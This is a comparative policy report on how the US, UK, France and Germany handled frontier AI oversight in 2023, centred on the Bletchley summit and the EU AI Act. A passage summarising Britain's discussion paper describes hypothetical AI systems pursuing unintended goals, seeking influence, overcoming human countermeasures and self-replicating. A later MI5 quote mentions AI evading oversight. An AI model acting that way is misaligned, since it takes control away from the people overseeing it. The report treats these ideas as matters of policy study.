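# How the United States, Britain, France and Germany approached oversight of frontier AI in 2023

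## The four governments and the decisions they faced in early 2023

In 2023 the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany had to decide how to oversee the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The San Francisco company OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. By May the heads of leading AI companies were meeting officials in the White House. Britain convened an international summit on the safety of such models and built a state body to test them. The United States relied first on promises from the companies and then on an executive order, a president's instruction to federal agencies. France and Germany acted mainly through the European Union, which was negotiating a general law on AI, the AI Act. In the autumn both countries resisted binding rules on the models themselves.

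None of the four countries had a law on frontier AI models at the start of 2023. They differed in how easily they could pass one and in whether the companies concerned were domestic.

### The models and their makers

A foundation model is trained on broad data, and its developer or others can then adapt it to many tasks. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical values inside it, until its outputs fit the data. GPT-4, for example, can summarise a contract, write software or answer a medical question, and other businesses can build their own products on it. According to *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, such models infer patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data and can show abilities that their developers did not envisage. That makes them harder to oversee than most products,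 because nobody can tell from a model's design everything it can do, and somebody has to test it to find out.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI systems as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones in existence. Which systems qualify therefore changes as the technology advances. GPT-4 was at the frontier in the spring of 2023, but a model of equal ability would be far behind it in 2026. Legislators who want to cover frontier models need a measurable proxy for capability, and both the United States and the European Union eventually settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model.

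A rule of thumb gives the amount:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words into which developers cut text. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token the model first computes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training procedure then runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained that version on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

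6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The rule is rough, and it suits models that use every parameter for every token. If a model activates only some of its parameters at a time, only those count. But developers plan the number of parameters and training tokens before training starts, so they can estimate the total compute in advance. A law can therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. However, compute measures what goes into a model and only indirectly indicates what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, and a threshold that once covered only frontier models starts to cover ordinary ones too.

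Most of the companies at the frontier in early 2023 were American. OpenAI and Anthropic had their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta were based nearby. Britain had DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014 and merged with its own AI research team in April 2023. That month, three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris, which had no product yet. Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, sold language models to businesses and public authorities. Neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha was at the frontier, though both would lobby over the AI Act. A duty on frontier developers would therefore fall first on American firms. The United States could regulate them directly, while Britain and the EU had to rely on control over access to their markets or on the companies' goodwill. In France and Germany, the debate also concerned the frontier companies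 that the two governments hoped to have one day.

### Who could decide what

In the United States only Congress can pass a federal law. A president can issue an executive order, but it must rest on the Constitution or existing statutes, and a later president can revoke it. From January 2023 Republicans controlled the House of Representatives and Democrats controlled the Senate and the presidency, so any bill on AI needed votes from both parties. *A Comparative Perspective on AI Regulation* (Benizri, Evers et al., 2023) reports that Congress was still at the hearings stage in July. Committees had held three hearings on AI in a single week of May, and Congress had not settled whether developers should need a licence or whether the country needed a new agency. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had published a framework of policy objectives but had not specified what a law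 would contain.

That left President Biden with the powers his agencies already held. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can act against discrimination when employers use AI in hiring. These powers concern what a company does to consumers or job applicants, so they give agencies little control over a model that is not yet on sale. A presidential order also guarantees little by itself. A 2019 order led to a requirement that agencies draw up plans for regulating AI, but Stanford University researchers found in December 2022 that only five of 41 major agencies had produced one, according to Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*. Brookings considered even that count generous, since only the health department's plan was thorough.

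Unlike an American president, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government could normally expect to pass the laws it wanted, because it had a majority in the House of Commons. Ministers used this as a reason to wait. The UK government's white paper (a formal statement of planned policy), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), pointed out that Parliament could reliably bring in targeted measures once a problem emerged. But *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) notes that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland hold their own powers over fields such as health and education. A general AI law would therefore have to rest on powers reserved to the national Parliament (such as data protection), win the consent of the devolved administrations, or go ahead against convention without it. Still, Britain lacked an AI law in 2023 mainly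 because its government did not want one yet.

France and Germany could still make policy at home. Both had had national AI strategies since 2018, and data protection authorities in both countries opened inquiries into ChatGPT. But rules on AI models for the European market were a matter for the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, which is then amended by the elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states. *Artificial intelligence act*, a European Parliament briefing on the proposal, records that Parliament and the Council are on an equal footing under the procedure for the AI Act. Both must accept the same text for the Act to pass, and it would then apply directly in every member state.

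In the Council, each government casts one vote, but population also counts. A law needs the support of at least 15 states that together hold 65 percent of the EU's people. Blocking one takes at least four states with more than 35 percent. France and Germany had about a third of the EU's population between them, so they needed two allies of reasonable size to stop the AI Act. Neither could write the law alone. The power to block differs from the power of the American president or the British prime minister, and it is strongest late in a negotiation, when the other parties want to finish.

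### What each had on paper

The United States started from two non-binding documents. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published one of them, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, on 4 October 2022. *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators* (Winters, 2022) lists its five principles: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to an automated decision. These are civil rights concerns, about the person whom a program turns down for a job or a loan. According to its legal disclaimer, the Blueprint does not constitute US government policy and creates no rights enforceable in court. It left the work to agencies with their existing powers, and Brookings found that no agency in any sector had the authority to enforce all five principles.

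The second document came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. Congress had directed it to write a framework for managing the risks of AI, which it published on 26 January 2023 after 18 months of work and about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers the whole organisation and means setting policies and deciding who is responsible. The other three apply to a particular system. "Map" means establishing the system's context and what could go wrong, "measure" means assessing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding which of them to treat and how. Companies can follow all, some or none of the framework. But according to Brookings, industry widely adopted NIST's 2014 cybersecurity framework, which was also voluntary,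 though usually only in part.

In the foreword to Britain's white paper, published on 29 March 2023, the minister wrote, "Initially, we do not intend to introduce new legislation." The government instead issued five principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection, finance and medicines, were to apply the principles in their own fields without new powers, and there would be no new AI regulator. Central government staff would watch for risks that fell between regulators' remits. Ministers expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles later, "when parliamentary time allows", unless experience showed that this was unnecessary. The duty would have bound developers only indirectly, through the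 regulators.

The white paper examined foundation models more closely than its light-touch reputation suggests. The UK government recognised that large language models, the foundation models behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one model could quickly spread to every product that other firms had built on it. This is a weakness of relying on sector regulators. Ministers nonetheless judged specific action premature and argued that placing too much responsibility on foundation model developers would hamper innovation. They suggested monitoring the compute used to train models, possibly with a legal duty to report models over a certain size. They reasoned that compute is much easier to assess than data or talent, though measuring it would be less useful if development became increasingly open-source. They asked the public for views but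 did not commit to the measure.

Roberts and colleagues thought it sensible to rely on sector regulators for many uses of AI, since a medical diagnosis deserves more scrutiny than warehouse logistics. They thought the greatest danger came from general-purpose systems, which are used across sectors, and warned that unless Britain changed direction, it could end up reluctantly following other countries' rules. Their criticism is strong because the government had accepted its main premise.

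The EU was two years ahead in drafting legislation. In April 2021 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), which sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk. The Commission wanted to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy before the product reached the market. Companies would have to make clear to users that chatbots were machines, and minimal-risk uses such as spam filters would carry no new duties. Companies that broke the rules would risk fines of up to 30 million euros or 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was larger. The rules would be legally binding, but Benizri and colleagues expected them to take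 effect no earlier than mid-2025.

Foundation models fitted this scheme badly. Bruegel traces the problem to European product law, which assumes that a product has a single, well-defined purpose, whereas a foundation model has none by which to classify it. If a small firm built a program for screening job applicants on another company's model, the 2021 draft would have made the small firm, as provider of a high-risk system, vouch for the system's data and accuracy. The company that trained the model might have had no obligations, even though only it knew how the model was trained. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) observes that the draft did not precisely address such models. The Council and the Parliament began to fill the gap with amendments, which would give France and Germany a chance to influence the rules.

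In early 2023, the American and British governments and the European Commission agreed on more than their later disputes suggest. All three focused first on how people use AI, and only then, if at all, on the underlying models. Their approaches differed in legal force, with the Commission proposing fines and the American and British governments offering guidance.

### Four yardsticks of leadership

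The British government and the European Union both said they intended to lead the world on AI governance, but they meant different things by it. Leadership on frontier AI can refer to at least four achievements, and a government may manage one without the others.

The first is recognising the danger. A government does well here if it said early and officially that the most capable models could cause large-scale harm, and explained how. A line in a speech counts for less than a published assessment that officials then have to act on. This is the easiest of the four to achieve, but a government that sees no danger has little reason to attempt the others.

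To check models, a state also needs people who can evaluate them, computers to run the evaluations, and access to the models, preferably before release. Without these it has to rely on what developers tell it. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information about frontier AI, so they urge governments to build regulatory capacity quickly. Evidence of that capacity includes staff, budget, access and published test results, but not stated intentions to monitor, of which the British white paper has many. The Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence*, a London think tank's assessment from autumn 2023, still found it unclear whether the proposed central functions would form a sufficiently capable unit.

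The third criterion is whether duties are binding, meaning that a company that refuses to comply faces a fine or a ban from the market rather than just the embarrassment of breaking a promise. This matters if, as Schuett and colleagues assume, developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Some duties fall in between, such as those based on an executive order, which bind until a president withdraws them.

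The last of the four is influence on other governments. Roberts and colleagues judged Britain partly by whether it would develop initiatives that other countries emulate. This influence is the hardest of the four to establish, because governments that face the same technology in the same year may adopt similar measures independently. Good evidence would be a definition or threshold taken from another country's earlier law, or a new institution whose founders say which existing one they modelled it on. A large market's rules can also change how companies behave abroad without any other government copying them, but that is influence over companies and needs separate evidence.

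## How each government described the danger

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Microsoft executives also signed, but no Meta leaders did.

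The one-sentence statement omits most of what its signatories might have disagreed about. It includes no explanation of how AI could cause extinction, no estimate of the probability, and no proposal for a law or an institution. Politicians could quote it without committing themselves to anything, so their own remarks around the quotation are better evidence of their views.

### Three speeches in the autumn of 2023

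Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in full in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She told members not to underestimate "the very real threats" from AI (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She said the technology was moving faster than even its developers had expected and the time left to guide it was shrinking. She wanted Parliament and the Council to adopt the AI Act quickly. She also proposed an international scientific panel on AI, like the one on climate change, and offered start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers. She did not explain how any of this would prevent extinction. The link was least obvious for the AI Act, which the Commission had drafted in 2021 to regulate uses such as credit scoring.

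Her colleague Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, had sounded calmer in a European Commission statement of 18 June. He said it was "not the time to press the pause button" and compared AI with early cars, which society began to regulate after accidents. That comparison suits harms from which a society can recover and learn, but the signatories of the extinction statement feared a harm from which it could not recover.

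Rishi Sunak quoted the same sentence in a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, after describing more familiar dangers (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that criminals could use it for cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that humanity could lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He told his listeners not to lose sleep over this and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the possible loss was so large that even a small probability of it justified some effort at prevention. But he gave no probability, so his argument could not establish how much effort was enough.

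Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because the government preferred to encourage innovation and because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Britain would instead build the expertise to test models inside government, since developers should not be "marking their own homework". Without legal powers, the government would still depend on those developers for access to their models, even though Sunak said they had incentives to go too fast. He said, however, that they had already given Britain privileged access.

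Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit at Bletchley Park. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) started with AI-enabled cyberattacks and with bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives. She said people often called these threats existential, and that they were "without question" profound. She then suggested that other harms were existential for the people affected, such as an elderly man who lost his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with deepfake photographs, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She also suggested that a flood of AI-generated falsehoods was existential for democracy. She argued that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

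Harris used "existential" in two senses. Losing health cover can ruin a person's life, but it does not threaten the survival of humanity. The remedies also have little in common, since auditing an insurer's algorithm will not stop a model from helping someone design a pathogen. Her argument is stronger as a point about priorities, because people were already suffering the harms in her examples, and a government that defined safety only by future catastrophes could neglect them. The White House had expressed the same civil rights concern a year earlier in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

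Unlike Sunak, she did not mention a loss of control over AI. Both of her large-scale examples involved people using AI to attack other people. But she went further than he did on law. She called the companies' voluntary commitments an initial step and warned that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit before public safety. She and President Biden wanted Congress to legislate.

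### The British discussion paper

The day before Sunak's speech, his government released a much more detailed account of the danger in *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit. Eight experts commented on it, including Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The government added a disclaimer that the paper does not represent its policy.

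On biological weapons, officials wrote that models could already tailor scientific instruction to a user and help troubleshoot laboratory experiments. They said it was unclear whether this added anything to a web search, because studies had not yet controlled for it. On cyberattacks, they reported that AI had helped skilled attackers create computer viruses that change over time to avoid detection. The models often made things up, which limited how much they helped, but officials expected the models to become more useful to attackers as they improved.

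The longer analysis of loss of control describes two ways it could happen. In the first, people gradually hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or more effective, until taking back control is no longer practical. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power. In the second, an AI system acts to increase its own influence. It would need both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome human countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious person's instructions, or from goals that the developers did not intend, since many goals are easier to reach if humans cannot interfere.

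Officials called a catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", and they had only early signs of the abilities that could lead to it. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of an opinionated language model, and in a later survey they agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often. No AI system could yet copy itself and survive independently on the internet, though researchers had found that AI agents could do some of the tasks involved.

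This analysis is useful because it makes specific claims that can be tested. Later tests could show whether models help novices more than a search engine does, or whether they can replicate themselves, and a government could adjust its view. Neither Sunak's speech nor von der Leyen's offers as much to check. Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023) also drew on more than 50 experts between April and September for an annex on future risks.

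Still, officials reached a modest conclusion, recommending more research whatever the likelihood of the worst outcomes. They described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would deny people its benefits, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's chapter on losing control of AI. The paper was not policy, so no official had to act on it. It is good evidence that the British government had examined the danger, though ministers may not have accepted every part of the analysis.

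### French and German ministers

France's economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, spoke mostly about competition. In Rome on 30 October, he and his German and Italian counterparts, Robert Habeck and Adolfo Urso, called on the EU to put AI at the centre of its industrial strategy, according to Agence Europe's *Italy, Germany and France want to put artificial intelligence at heart of EU industrial policy*. At Bletchley that week, Le Maire urged the EU to "innovate" before regulating if it wanted to stay in the race with the United States and China, the news site CSactu reported. In Toulouse on 11 December, President Emmanuel Macron similarly warned that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent.

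Le Maire took the same position in February 2024, in a speech at the opening of Google's AI centre in Paris. In *Discours de Bruno Le Maire à l'occasion de l'ouverture du Hub IA* (Le Maire, 2024), he described regulating before innovating as a European habit and welcomed Google as a competitor that would help France to succeed. These remarks are about the drawbacks of regulating too early, and someone could agree with all of them whether they believed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or thought the idea absurd. The French government's endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration is better evidence of its view of the danger.

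German ministers spoke about risk more directly, though they tended to mention opportunities first. Habeck, the vice-chancellor, said on arriving at the summit on 2 November that AI was primarily a major opportunity, according to a dpa news agency report in Meta.mk's *Germany's Habeck*. He said the EU wanted to regulate the use of AI because people could misuse it, but that the aim was not to restrict the technology itself. Later that month, at the German government's digital summit in Jena, he and Volker Wissing, the digital minister, both firmly opposed restrictions on the basic technology, as Aussiedlerbote's *Controversy at digital summit on AI* reports. On 1 December, Wissing opposed both a race to regulate and a race to deregulate, according to *Digitalminister Wissing* (2023), a press release from Bitkom, the German digital industry association.

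A meeting of the German parliament's digital committee on 15 November makes the reasoning behind these short remarks clearer. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), an extract from the minutes, records a question about whether the declaration dwelt too much on remote risks. Anna Christmann, the economy ministry's commissioner for start-ups, answered that the focus on frontier AI was important because more was to come, but that governments also had to watch the effects of current models closely. Harris had made much the same case two weeks earlier. Benjamin Brake of the digital ministry said that Germany had pushed for a session on AI's opportunities, but conceded that the summit had concentrated on risks, including some that might be far off.

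Habeck had also raised open-source models at the summit. His official Daniela Brönstrup told the committee that these were a double-edged sword, because the openness that lets people inspect a model could also create a security risk. This concern is hard to reconcile with the idea that only uses are dangerous, because a developer who publishes a model's parameters makes a decision about the model itself before anyone has chosen a use for it.

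There is also a hint that Germany was tougher at Bletchley than its later position suggests. In a set of parliamentary questions, members of the opposition party AfD cited a *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* report that Germany had sought mandatory safety tests at the summit and had apparently failed to get them. *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park*, the government's January 2024 reply, did not address that claim. The evidence is thin because it comes from a press report cited in an opposition party's questions.

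### The risk paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November, 28 countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany, issued *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) with the European Union. One paragraph covers the risks of frontier AI in more specific terms than most diplomatic texts use.

The Bletchley Declaration, which all four governments signed, said that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, which it defined as the most capable general-purpose models and some specialised systems with harmful capabilities. Substantial risks could come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model does something its makers and users did not want. The declaration said these problems arise partly because the models' capabilities "are not fully understood"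 and are therefore hard to predict. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about the chance that frontier systems would amplify disinformation.

The strongest claim in the Bletchley Declaration's paragraph on frontier AI risks is that there is potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not, "stemming from the most significant capabilities of these AI models". The paragraph lists both misuse and problems of control, without Sunak's reassurance that losing control was the most unlikely case. By signing the declaration, France and Germany acknowledged the danger of losing control, which Harris left out of her speech the same day and Habeck, who spoke of misuse, did not mention on his arrival.

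The signatories also avoided the words "extinction" and "existential" in the Bletchley Declaration. One reader, in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, noted that the text did not allude to an AI takeover or the death of all humans, but still graded the wording a B+. Most of the declaration's claims about risk include "may" or "potential". The governments said it was especially urgent to deepen their understanding of the risks and of actions to address them, which is a weaker position than calling for a law.

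Daniela Kluckert, a junior minister in the German digital ministry, told the parliamentary committee that the participating states had agreed on the text of the declaration beforehand and that the EU had taken a strong role as negotiator for its members. Its phrases are therefore unlikely to have originated with France or Germany. But both governments signed voluntarily, and in its answer of January 2024 the German government described the agreement as a success.

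### The declaration against the joint paper

On 18 November, 17 days after the declaration, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on the AI Act, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the three governments said AI's inherent risks lie in how people apply it, not in "the technology itself". They wanted the Act to regulate applications and leave foundation models to codes of conduct.

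The joint paper arguably contradicts the Bletchley declaration, if both describe the same danger. At Bletchley, France and Germany had attributed potentially catastrophic harm to the capabilities of the models, but in the joint paper they attributed the inherent risks to applications and expressly excluded the technology.

The difference also matters in practice, because some of the harm that worried the signatories could begin before there is an application to regulate. A model with unintended goals may act on them while its developer is still testing it. Nobody can withdraw a model with dangerous capabilities once its parameters are public, as the chairs noted in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). The UK Government had warned in its discussion paper that users often discover abilities that testing before release missed, and that people with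 access to a trained model can improve it cheaply. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on such a model can check whether the tool treats applicants fairly, but it has neither the means nor much reason to find out whether the model can help to make a pathogen.

The joint paper was arguably consistent with the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The signatories accepted that countries might classify risks according to national circumstances and legal frameworks, and they noted the relevance of cooperation on codes of conduct. They did not promise binding laws on models. The joint paper's codes of conduct could follow principles that the G7 group of large democracies was developing, which seems to be the kind of cooperation the signatories had in mind.

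The sentence about inherent risks may also have a narrower meaning than it seems. It directly follows a proposal to regulate general-purpose systems instead of the models inside them. In January 2024 the German government explained that it had always seen the AI Act as product regulation, which should apply where risks actually arise. On this reading, the three governments were describing, in careless language, where a particular law should apply.

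The reply works as a defence of the policy, because the declaration does not rule out codes of conduct, and a government can believe that a model is dangerous and still think that a badly designed law would make matters worse. But it does not justify the sentence about "the technology itself", which describes where the danger comes from. The freedom to choose a national approach applies only to the remedy. The three governments could have written that the AI Act was the wrong instrument for models if that was all they meant.

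The rest of the joint paper also suggests, contrary to that sentence, that models themselves carry risk. The governments of Italy, France and Germany wanted developers to describe each model's capabilities and limits, to secure foundation models "against abuse", and to report on tests such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. These measures apply to a model however it is used.

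In Germany, the economy ministry worked on both the Bletchley summit and the government's position on the AI Act, so the declaration and the joint paper were not the work of diplomats and economic officials acting separately. Brönstrup, who led the preparations for Bletchley, came from Habeck's economy ministry. In the committee meeting of 15 November, her colleague Christmann praised the summit and also set out the government's line for Brussels, which was to distinguish between developing a model and applying it. Development would carry transparency duties, and the core of the Act would cover application. This position was more moderate than the joint paper's sentence because it still allowed some regulation of the model itself. The German government most likely held the same view of the danger as it had two weeks earlier, and had accepted the joint paper's stark wording for use in a negotiation.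 It is harder to tell whether France had changed its view, because its ministers had said less about the danger.

### Three questions that are often merged

Arguments about these texts often conflate three questions: whether the danger is real, whether it lies in the model or in its use, and whether the state should act now. A government's answer to one does not settle the others. Sunak took the danger seriously and thought it lay in the models, but declined to legislate. The Commission had proposed a binding law in 2021, but it barely covered the models. France's and Germany's resistance to binding rules therefore does not show that they thought the danger imaginary, and a leader who quoted the extinction statement did not necessarily want such rules.

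The table gives each government's answers in the autumn of 2023.

| Government | Is the danger real? | Does it lie in the model or its use? | Should the state act now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes. Harris stressed cyberattacks and bioweapons, and gave present harms equal attention | Both. Developers were to submit safety test results, and hospitals were to have a reporting system for unsafe AI | Yes, through executive action first, with legislation to follow |
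| United Kingdom | Yes, though Sunak thought a loss of control very unlikely | Largely in the model, whose capabilities the state should test, though people could also misuse it | Yes, by building expertise in government, but without new laws yet |
| France | Yes, in the declaration. Ministers' own remarks were mainly about competition | In the model according to the declaration, and in its use according to the joint paper | Yes for applications, by law. For models, codes of conduct without sanctions at first |
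| Germany | Yes. Habeck named misuse, and Christmann expected more risk from frontier AI | The same two answers as France, though Habeck also raised the risks of open-source models | The same as France, with transparency duties for developers |

None of the four governments denied the danger, and all wanted the state to do something about it. They disagreed mainly about how the law should treat the models. On that point Britain was closer to France and Germany than Sunak's language suggests, since all three wanted to hold off on binding rules for developers. Only Harris wanted legislation, and she had no majority in Congress to pass it.

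### How the language had changed by late 2026

The EU's final AI Act, which France and Germany approved with the other member states in 2024, uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It thus attributes part of the danger to the models themselves, as the declaration had done, and does not keep the joint paper's wording.

In Britain, loss of control appeared in a discussion paper with a disclaimer and later in the security services' public warnings. According to the House of Lords Library, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic intelligence agency MI5, raised it on 16 October 2025 in his annual update on threats to the country. He described a potential future risk from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", but said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". He hedged much as Sunak had,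 but he was speaking as the head of an agency whose job is to prepare for threats. By late 2026 Prime Minister Burnham was warning of a "tipping point", which was more urgent language than Sunak's advice not to lose sleep.

The American position changed more. Harris had called the large-scale threats profound "without question", and she disagreed with others over which further harms deserved the same attention. President Trump dismissed safety warnings about AI as a hoax, whereas all four governments had agreed in 2023 that the danger was real.

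## The Bletchley Park summit and the meetings that followed

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety, which his government held on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the estate north of London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. A summit cannot bind anyone, but its host chooses the guests and the subject, drafts a text for them to accept, and can ask them to meet again. The British government did not intend to legislate, and Britain's best-known AI laboratory belonged to Google, so a summit was an easy way to influence other governments and the American companies.

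### Five objectives and a narrow subject

In September the British government published five objectives for the summit, none of which required a government to change its laws. Britain wanted participants to reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action, and to agree on a process for working together internationally. They would also consider what individual organisations should do to make their models safer, and where countries could collaborate on safety research, such as methods of evaluating what a model can do. The last objective was to show how safe development would let people around the world benefit from AI.

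The organisers had practical reasons for keeping the agenda to frontier models. The G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the United Nations were already working on AI more broadly, and the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the press release for the opening day, presented the summit as complementing their work. Frontier models also suited an international meeting because a model that helps someone make a pathogen can cause harm far from the country where its developer trained it, whereas a country can deal with a biased recruitment program under its own employment law. O'Sullivan (2023), in *AI Safety Summit*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, said the concern was about risks that humans struggle to foresee, and urged Britain to take a problem-solving role.

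But the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, pointed out that there was no agreed way to determine whether a model was at the frontier. Some people in the industry claimed that no model then in use qualified. A company that took this view could endorse every statement about frontier AI and still maintain that none applied to its current products. The governments at Bletchley defined the frontier in words, without a compute threshold like the one President Biden had set in his executive order two days earlier.

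### The invitation to China

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed in September that Britain had invited China to the summit, and the decision divided the Conservative Party. Newspapers had just reported that police had arrested a researcher in Parliament on suspicion of spying for China, which he denied. Liz Truss, the previous prime minister, asked Sunak to withdraw the invitation. She argued that the Chinese government saw AI as a means of state control and national security, so it would not share the West's aims.

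Sunak answered in his speech of 26 October that no serious strategy for AI could leave out one of the leading AI powers. He was concerned with whether an agreement would work without China, whereas Truss was asking whether Britain could trust it. If Chinese developers can build dangerous models, limits that only Western countries accept will not prevent the harm. But governments that discuss in detail how to make a model behave dangerously may teach a rival to do it.

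Britain dealt with this by dividing the programme. China could take part in the general discussion and sign the declaration, but Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said beforehand that it might not be appropriate for China to join sessions meant for like-minded countries. China signed the declaration, and Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, spoke on the first day. According to BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety 'Bletchley Declaration'* (2023), he offered more dialogue on AI safety and said that all countries, whatever their size, had equal rights to develop and use AI.

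In his closing remarks, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that those who had opposed inviting China and those who had thought it would never agree to anything had both been wrong. He was right about the declaration, which China signed. But China did not join the next day's statement on testing, which was the more practical of the two texts. Inviting China therefore secured its agreement that the problem existed, but left open whether it would accept any particular check on its developers.

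Britain's next government faced the same choice. When David Lammy, the Labour foreign secretary, went to Beijing in October 2024, *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) urged him to raise the subject.

### Who came and who stayed away

Kamala Harris represented the United States, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, shared the stage with Wu on the first day. Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only leader of a G7 country besides Sunak to attend. Ursula von der Leyen represented the European Commission, and António Guterres represented the United Nations. The business leaders included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who had founded xAI that year.

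Emmanuel Macron and the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, did not attend. They sent their economy ministers, Bruno Le Maire and Robert Habeck, which fits the way their governments approached the subject that autumn. Their absence is weak evidence of indifference, since Joe Biden and the leaders of Canada and Japan did not travel to Bletchley either, and France agreed to host the next full summit. In the UK government's press release, a spokesperson for the French presidency welcomed a long-term effort to understand and respond to the risks of "certain Frontier AI models", which was more specific than anything Le Maire said that week.

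### What the signatories of the declaration undertook

The Bletchley Declaration is best known for its account of potentially catastrophic risks, but it is less specific about what governments should do. The 28 countries and the EU agreed to identify the risks that concerned them all and build a scientific understanding of them. Each would also develop its own policies in proportion to those risks, working with the others where appropriate. They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

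The signatories had less to offer on companies. They agreed that those who develop the most capable models have a particular responsibility for making them safe, for example by testing them. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. As BusinessLIVE reported, they also wanted better tools for safety testing and more expertise in the public sector.

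The Bletchley Declaration left the hardest questions open: how much risk was too much, which tests a model should pass, and who would decide whether it had passed. Countries did not have to report on progress, and one that did nothing would break no specific promise. The most definite commitment was to hold more meetings. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, called the declaration an important first step and told reporters that getting so many of the key people into one room was an achievement in itself.

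Her claim is modest and correct. The American and Chinese governments had not previously signed the same account of what the most capable models might do. A shared account makes later bargaining easier because the parties no longer have to argue about whether there is a problem. The signatories still have to bargain, though, and they set no deadline for doing so.

### The second-day statement on testing

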